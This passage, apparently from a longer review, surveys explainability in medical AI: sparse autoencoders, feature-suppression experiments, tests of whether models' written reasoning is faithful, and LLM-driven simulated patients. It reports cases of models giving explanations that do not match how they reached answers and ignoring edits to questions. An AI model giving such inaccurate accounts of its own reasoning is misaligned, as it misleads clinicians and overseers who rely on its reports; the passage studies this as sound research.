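Here h is the original list, each d is a fixed pattern of 1,000 numbers, and each a is the strength of that pattern in this X-ray. In a common version, training minimises the following quantity, in which ĥ is the reconstructed list:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

The first part of the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so most feature strengths end up at zero. A person or another model then looks at the images in which a feature is strongest and names the feature, for example "pacemaker".

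*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to large medical image models. The features reproduced up to 94.1 per cent of the variation in the original numbers, and ten features recovered up to 87.8 per cent of the performance on later tasks. A language model could describe features in words, and the researchers could use descriptions to search for images.

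This is good evidence that a short list of features can hold most of the useful information, but weaker evidence that the list is safe to rely on, because both percentages depend mostly on common patterns. The reconstruction could omit a sign that appears in one patient in a thousand with little change to either figure.

The names given to features also need checking. *MedSAE* (2025) describes a similar study of MedCLIP, a model that relates chest X-rays to text. A medical language model named the features, which matched clinical concepts better than MedCLIP's original numbers did. But the researchers tested only one version of MedCLIP, and they say medical experts still need to validate the results.

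A feature with an accurate name can still be medically irrelevant. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) used a different method to find the concepts behind a model's judgement of whether a chest X-ray was normal. One of the most important was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. These show that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. A hospital that wanted to screen people no doctor had seen would need to know that the model relies on wiring.

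To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers can suppress it and see whether the output changes. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes such an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, severe pain in the upper right abdomen and mildly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about, and it suggested visual disturbances.

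The researchers used a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates the network's calculations as well as its activity. They found that the symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which in turn activated features for its other symptoms. When they suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits an alternative diagnosis of bile-duct or gallbladder disease.

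This closely resembles one of the Maryland team's causal chains, but it runs through the model's representation of the disease rather than through a patient's body. It also covers only one question. The researchers had grouped several features under the name "preeclampsia", and their map of the calculation was approximate and left some activity unexplained.

### Does written reasoning explain the answer?

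Doctors can read a language model's reasoning without special tools, but an explanation is faithful only if it reports what actually produced the output, and a sensible argument may not do that. Queloz and Beckmann give an example in which Claude describes a correct method that it did not use. Asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude describes the school method of adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens. Researchers who examined the calculation found that one pathway had computed an approximate total near 92 and another had computed the last digit, 5, which together give 95.

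In medicine, researchers have mostly tested faithfulness from outside, by changing the question or the reasoning and seeing how the model responds. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models this way on four sets of medical questions. One question was which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and a model correctly answered acetazolamide. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

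Xu and colleagues made similar changes to patients' age and sex, to negations and to the severity of conditions. Across the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same in an average of 72.9 per cent of cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 26 to 96 per cent. The lowest rate does not necessarily indicate the most careful reading, because that model answered only 24 per cent of the original questions correctly and often changed its answer after an edit.

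The researchers also damaged the written reasoning, for example by deleting a step or replacing a decisive word, and had the model continue from there. This typically had little effect on accuracy, which also did not fall when they asked for answers without any reasoning.

These results make it hard to treat the reasoning as a record of how the models reached their answers, but the 72.9 per cent probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5 per cent of them. A good doctor might also keep the answer without mentioning a change of age that made no difference. The figure therefore includes both harmless omissions and plain misreadings like the one about mountain sickness. In the test with damaged reasoning, the models could still see the question, so they may have solved it from scratch. Most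 of the models were also small, with 7 to 14 billion weights, and far less capable than the best models of late 2026.

Larger commercial models have shown similar weaknesses. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), researchers removed one step at a time from the models' reasoning on medical questions. Few steps were individually necessary, and removing a step improved accuracy more often than it reduced it. The researchers accept that their way of hiding steps may have affected the results. In another test, misleading hints reduced accuracy substantially.

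Removing one step at a time can miss reasoning that matters. If two steps both state that a patient is pregnant, deleting either one may not change the answer, even though the model relies on the pregnancy. Conversely, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) warns that a changed answer does not by itself show that the original explanation was faithful. The edit may just have confused the model.

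Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. The radiologists who benefited from GPT-4's step-by-step advice could compare each step with the scan, and that check works however GPT-4 reached its diagnosis. But the check would not reveal whether the diagnosis depended on something missing from the text, such as the wires on a chest X-ray.

### The case against self-explanation

In *Explaining Explaining*, their 2024 paper, Nirenburg and colleagues argue that no amount of work on these methods will solve the problem. Their argument has five steps:

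1. In critical work, people need to know how a system reached its output before they can trust it.
2. Most current AI is machine-learned, and nobody can explain how it works in ordinary human terms.
3. Research on "explainable AI" changes the meaning of "explanation". It produces justifications after the fact, which may not be the real reasons for an output.
4. Research on what users want from explanations cannot meet those needs while the underlying system is machine-learned.
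5. To explain itself, a system must first understand what it is doing, which requires a high-quality knowledge base that combines causes with statistics.

They conclude that generative AI techniques "are, and will remain, unexplainable", and that developers should use authored knowledge wherever a system's reasoning needs an explanation. They make exceptions for non-critical tools such as machine translation and for physical skills such as a robot's balance. They also accept unexplained X-ray software if it assists an expert who knows its reliability and weaknesses. This last exception covers much of medical AI, so the argument applies mainly to systems that would act on their own.

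The third step describes much written reasoning well, but not additive models or concept bottlenecks, which calculate the answer from the scores. The preeclampsia explanation came after the fact, but the experimenters tested it by suppressing the supposed cause. The explanation is also a counterexample to the second step, since a doctor can follow the route from symptoms to disease to further symptoms. The claim that generative AI will *remain* unexplainable is a forecast, and the paper gives no separate argument for it.

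Queloz and Beckmann challenge the fifth step. They imagine a doctor who has asked a model about a puzzling case and must decide whether to trust its diagnosis. A complete description of the model's arithmetic would not help her, because the same kind of arithmetic produces both good and absurd diagnoses. A benchmark score of 95 per cent does not show whether this case is among the 5 per cent the model gets wrong. She could look at the model's record on similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on the disease she is trying to identify. She therefore has to ask whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes and symptoms are related. In Queloz and Beckmann's view, this means asking whether the model understands the disease, even if she does not use the word "understand".

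They say that a model understands a case if the case correctly activates internal machinery that reflects the relevant structure of the subject, and that machinery controls the output. The route through preeclampsia would count as understanding, at least for that type of case. If they are right, a system can understand something without an authored knowledge base.

One objection is that doctors trust laboratory tests without asking whether the analyser understands blood. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that an analyser does the same job every time, whereas this doctor consulted the model because her case was unusual. That reply is fair for unusual cases, but a model's good record on ordinary patients may be enough reason to trust it with similar patients. Their definition is also hard to apply in a clinic because it requires inspecting the model's internal workings. As a substitute, they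 suggest behavioural tests, such as checking whether irrelevant changes of wording alter the answer, but they accept that these are not conclusive.

Their account also partly supports Nirenburg and colleagues. A language model may use one mechanism to perform a task and another to describe it. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft", and then correctly said that the two words do not rhyme. So a model that understands a disease might still give a false account of how it reached a diagnosis.

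Nirenburg and colleagues' own agents have an advantage here, because their panels translate the concepts the agents reason with. But MYCIN's explanations also came from the rules it reasoned with, and they could not show a doctor why steroid use was evidence for *E. coli*.

### Three meanings of "unexplainable"

The strongest meaning is that no explanation exists. The preeclampsia experiment refutes this as a general claim about learned models, but it doesn't show how many of their outputs have explanations a person could follow.

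There is strong evidence for a weaker claim, that current methods find only part of the explanation. Even the best reconstruction by Wesp and colleagues missed 5.9 per cent of the variation. Queloz and Beckmann describe research on GPT-2, an early language model, in which twenty searches for the mechanism behind a task found several mechanisms that were each sufficient for the task but had little in common. In some models, when researchers suppress one mechanism, another takes over. A developer who suppressed the "wiring" feature therefore could not assume that the model had stopped using wires, whereas deleting the asthma graph from the pneumonia model certainly removed that graph's effect.

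The remaining possibility is that human concepts do not fit what the model learned. Better tools would not remove this difficulty, because a complete account of the model might still use unfamiliar ideas. But people can sometimes understand unfamiliar ideas. To find the month eight months after June, the language model Llama-3.1-8B adds 8 and 6 with the same decimal addition mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, then converts 14 to February. Researchers had expected it to add months on a cycle of 12. Most people would not use the model's method, but it can be explained in a sentence.

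Medicine may contain similar cases. No physician had used a GERD level before the Maryland team invented it, yet a gastroenterologist can learn what it means from a few paragraphs on a form. A learned model might combine signs that no textbook groups together, and doctors could name the combination if someone defined it clearly and showed them examples. Other combinations may involve so many small effects that no definition short enough to use would be accurate.

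## Combining authored knowledge with language models

Developers who cannot explain a language model can still use one if they limit what it decides. The Maryland group, whose leading members now work at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, has rebuilt its agents on this principle. A few years earlier, *Content-Centric Computational Cognitive Modeling* (Nirenburg, McShane and English, 2020) had listed "opaque modeling based on machine learning" among the ways researchers avoid the slow, expensive work of recording knowledge.

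### Who decides what in the group's agents

Nirenburg, McShane and Oruganti (2025), in *Metacognition in Content-Centric Computational Cognitive C4 Modeling*, describe two jobs for language models, the first of which is choosing words. Suppose a simulated patient returns to her doctor, who asks how she is. Authored knowledge determines what she conveys, for example that her symptoms have eased since the last visit, and produces several candidate sentences, such as "I'm feeling better" and "It doesn't hurt as much now". A language model then picks the one that best fits the conversation.

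The language model's second job is to select which texts or instructions the agents should interpret to add to their own ontology and vocabulary. The group was still building this part in 2025. The authored part remains large. *HARMONIC* (2024), which describes the group's design for robots, puts it at 9,000 concepts and about 25,000 meanings of English words and phrases.

The group lets a language model choose the sentence because the choice requires a command of language but does not determine the content. This reasoning is mostly right, but wording can matter in a diagnosis. An achalasia patient might say "I have trouble swallowing" or "food sticks in my chest". An ontology could record both as difficulty swallowing, but a student could learn roughly where the trouble is from the second. A panel could display both candidates and mark the one the model chose, but it could not show why the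 model chose it.

Language models are less constrained in a related program that disguises who wrote a text. When the program's authored engine cannot disguise a text well enough, a language model suggests paraphrases. These can introduce meanings that the authored part did not supply, which cannot happen when a model only picks from an authored list.

The filter could do more lasting damage, because an agent never interprets the texts that the filter rejects. Nirenburg and colleagues say people can read the output of every module in their systems, so a reader could inspect a concept that an agent had learned. To find a concept the agent had missed, the reader would also need a record of the rejected texts.

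### Patients played by a language model

Many recent simulated patients rely far more on the language model. *Development and pilot evaluation of a large language model-based clinical simulation system* (Maimaris, Tedino and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the University of Pavia for gastroenterology, which the Maryland simulator also covers.

A case starts as a brief description, which either the user supplies or the program picks at random from 100 one-sentence descriptions written by a language model. The model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then fills in a template with the patient's history, examination findings, test reports, diagnosis and best treatment. A faster model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the finished case and plays the patient. The researchers used two models because the ones that wrote the best cases took more than 30 seconds to answer, which is too long for a conversation.

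A gastroenterologist checked the study's 20 cases and found no medical errors. Two trainee specialists then each worked through all 20 and found problems in 9 of their 40 consultations. In three, the simulator gave test results the trainee had not requested, and in two it left out a result the trainee had requested. After the simulator was adjusted, six other trainees rated its accuracy at 4.42 out of 5 on average and reported no further significant problems. All eight trainees were co-authors of the paper, and the study did not measure what anyone learned.

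The gastroenterologist checked the written cases, but a student can ask about things a case does not mention. *PatientSim* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) measured what a language model adds in this situation. Its simulated patients visit an emergency department, and each has a 24-item profile based on real hospital records. The researchers let the model answer questions the profile did not cover, because refusing would have restricted the conversation.

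With Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, 38.7 per cent of the informative sentences contained something not in the profile. Four doctors rated the plausibility of these sentences at an average of 3.91 out of 4. A second language model classified only 1.9 per cent of the sentences that drew on the profile as contradicting it.

The added details are assumptions in the sense used here, although nobody chose them in advance. Even a plausible detail can mislead a student. Suppose the profile of a simulated pneumonia patient does not mention travel, and the patient tells the student that she has just come off a long flight. A real pneumonia patient could truthfully say so, but the student would have good reason to suspect a blood clot in the lung.

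In *Large Language Model–Powered AI-Assisted Simulated Patient for Nursing Education*, Chan, Hung and colleagues (2026) count unsupported medical details as errors. Their simulated patients for nursing students in Hong Kong follow scripts that clinical experts approved. The researchers asked each of 25 questions in five separate sessions and compared the 125 answers with the scripts. For example, an answer was inconsistent if a malaria patient denied having a cough that was in the script.

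In the first version, 62.4 per cent of answers were inconsistent. Among other changes, the team then added sample dialogues and stricter instructions and made the model's output less random, which reduced the figure to 16.8 per cent, or 21 answers. Of these, six added a symptom and five got the timing of the illness wrong.

The figures of 1.9 and 16.8 per cent are not comparable. Kyung and colleagues counted contradictions sentence by sentence, while Chan and colleagues also counted additions and included questions designed to make the patient drop its role or reveal hidden facts. Both systems used models that are now well behind the best available.

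A low error rate adds up over a conversation. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians judged 96.9 per cent of a simulated patient's turns to be consistent with the medical record. If errors were independent, a patient would answer 20 questions without an error about 53 per cent of the time (0.969²⁰ ≈ 0.53). *VeriSim* (2026) describes one remedy, a separate check that compares everything the patient says with the record. This can catch contradictions, but if the record does not mention travel, the check can only block the answer about the flight or let it through.

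### The authored patient and the Pavia patient

| | Authored reflux patient | Pavia simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Six diseases of the oesophagus by 2007, each followed over months or years | 20 cases from across gastroenterology, and new ones on request |
| Cost | Long collaboration between physicians and engineers for each disease, then minutes for each patient | A model drafts each case and a specialist checks it; the patient's replies cost well under a cent per consultation |
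| Conversation | Menus and prepared answers in the first trial | Free typing or speech |
| Reproducibility | The same profile and treatment give the same course of disease, apart from a few random values | The written case stays the same, but the patient's answers can vary |
| Visible assumptions | Stages, values and limits, mostly without the evidence | The full case report, but no model of the disease |

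The Pavia simulator is clearly better for practising interviews on a wide range of diseases, but its conversations may have flaws that specialists noticed in a similar system in Malay. *Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model* reports that some of that system's simulated patients explained too much, and that one specialist remarked that a patient would not usually describe every symptom in one sentence.

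The authored patient is better for showing the effects of treatment over time. Suppose a student tells the coffee drinker to give up coffee and come back in three months. The Maryland program calculates her condition from her acid exposure, and a teacher can trace the result to a row in a table. The Pavia template includes the best treatment plan but no rules for how the disease would develop under a different plan, so the language model has to generate the outcome without them. The outcome may be good, but a teacher who disagreed with it would have no value or rule to dispute.

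Kyung and colleagues avoid this problem by simulating only one visit, because they think current methods for modelling treatment over time could produce misleading or unsafe conclusions. The Maryland group's newer agents also avoid it, by using an authored model to calculate the patient's symptoms and a language model only for the wording.

### Medical knowledge drafted by machine

Language models can also help to write the authored knowledge itself. Before modern language models existed, the Maryland group planned for agents to do similar work by reading medical papers and adding facts to disease models (McShane, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2015, *Learning Components of Computational Models from Texts*). For example, "GERD can be treated by a proton pump inhibitor" and "your doctor may recommend a proton pump inhibitor" would both produce an entry listing the drug as a treatment for reflux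 disease. An agent that read a report of a mother and daughter with achalasia would record a possible genetic cause for those two patients only.

The group concluded that agents could learn parts of a disease model this way but not a whole one, because papers omit much of what a simulator needs. Besides the course of a disease before symptoms, papers leave out facts that are too obvious to publish, such as that a large tumour was once small. They also leave out details that doctors don't need, such as whether a drug heals at a steady rate, but the program has to use some rate.

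By 2015, the group's own reflux model contained more of these unpublished values. Each drug reduced acid exposure by a different amount for each patient, instead of always lowering it to one hour. A simulated patient called Fred has an effective exposure of 2.8 hours a day, and he gets ulcers only if it is at least 2.7. A weak drug lowers it to 2.5 hours, so he remains ill but avoids ulcers. The team set Fred's 2.7-hour threshold to express a hypothesis about why some patients get sicker than others, and no medical paper contains it.

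A modern language model could fill all these gaps in seconds, but the values it guessed would look the same as values taken from text. Reviewers would therefore have to find out which values are supported by evidence.

Clinical guidelines are easier to convert because experts have already written down the recommendations. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn British guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer into rules that a computer can run. Each step produces an intermediate result that people can inspect. Experts found that the models translated most recommendations correctly. The team also tried the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 patient descriptions.

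Few people know enough about both medicine and programming to check such rules alone. *Computer-Interpretable Quality Indicators for Intensive Care Medicine* describes an intermediate version that both clinicians and programmers could read, written using only medical concepts, numbers and words such as AND and NOT. The first attempt contained many errors, which clinicians could look for without reading code.

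Some content may disappear before reviewers see it. *MedGuideX* (2026) describes a system that discards any recommendation it cannot express as a condition and an action. This could remove advice to discuss a patient's wishes, and someone who read only the finished rules would not know the advice had existed.

Two studies from outside clinical practice show how much correction machine drafts can need. In *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (2026), an AI drafted nine records of the evidence in two genetics papers. A human reviewer approved one without comment, approved three with comments and edited five. The reviewer also compared the drafts with the papers and added two records that the AI had missed. In *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (2026), experts reviewed 429 links that GPT-4o had proposed between concepts in different ontologies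 and rejected 19.8 per cent. The researchers had no complete list of valid links, so they could not calculate how many GPT-4o had missed.

*Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes* (2026) reports that AI agents described the anatomical features of species in formal terms about as consistently as human experts agree with one another. This is strong evidence that machines can apply an existing ontology, but it does not show that they can supply values nobody has measured.

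Language models can also check published medical knowledge. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* found that models could not yet update cancer guidelines well enough on their own. But when models audited 28 recently updated guidelines, they found inconsistencies in the content of most of them. One was an error in the formula for a leukaemia risk score, which could have led a doctor to treat a high-risk patient as low-risk.

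### What stays explainable in a hybrid

McShane, Nirenburg and English, in *Agents in the Long Game of AI*, recommend building agents around authored knowledge and then adding selected results from machine learning. They argue that this provides the power of machine learning without sacrificing explainability. The claim holds only for decisions that the authored knowledge determines.

Michael Wu, the achalasia patient, asks about risks before agreeing to an endoscopy. Authored rules use his traits to decide whether he asks. If a language model chose only the wording, replacing it with another model might change his sentence, but he would still ask about the risks. A panel showing which traits triggered the question would therefore give the real reason he asked.

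The claim would fail for an agent whose filter had rejected an important paper. Suppose the agent learns about reflux treatments by reading, and the filter discards a report on a better operation. When a doctor asks why the agent recommends a drug, it answers that the drug is the best treatment in its ontology. This accurately describes the agent's reasoning, but the agent would have recommended the operation if the filter had kept the report.

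Developers could look for such cases by replacing the language model and rerunning the agent. If a decision changes, the authored knowledge does not fully explain it. An unchanged decision is less informative, because both models may have rejected the same paper.

When a language model drafts rules and a person approves them, the language model plays no part in running the rules once they are fixed. The program can therefore show which rule produced each output, though, like MYCIN, it may not contain the reason for the rule. A physician who had proposed the 160 days might remember the patients or the paper behind the figure, but the reason a language model gives for a number may not reflect how it produced that number. Reviewers could instead look for a source for every drafted value and label values without one as guesses.
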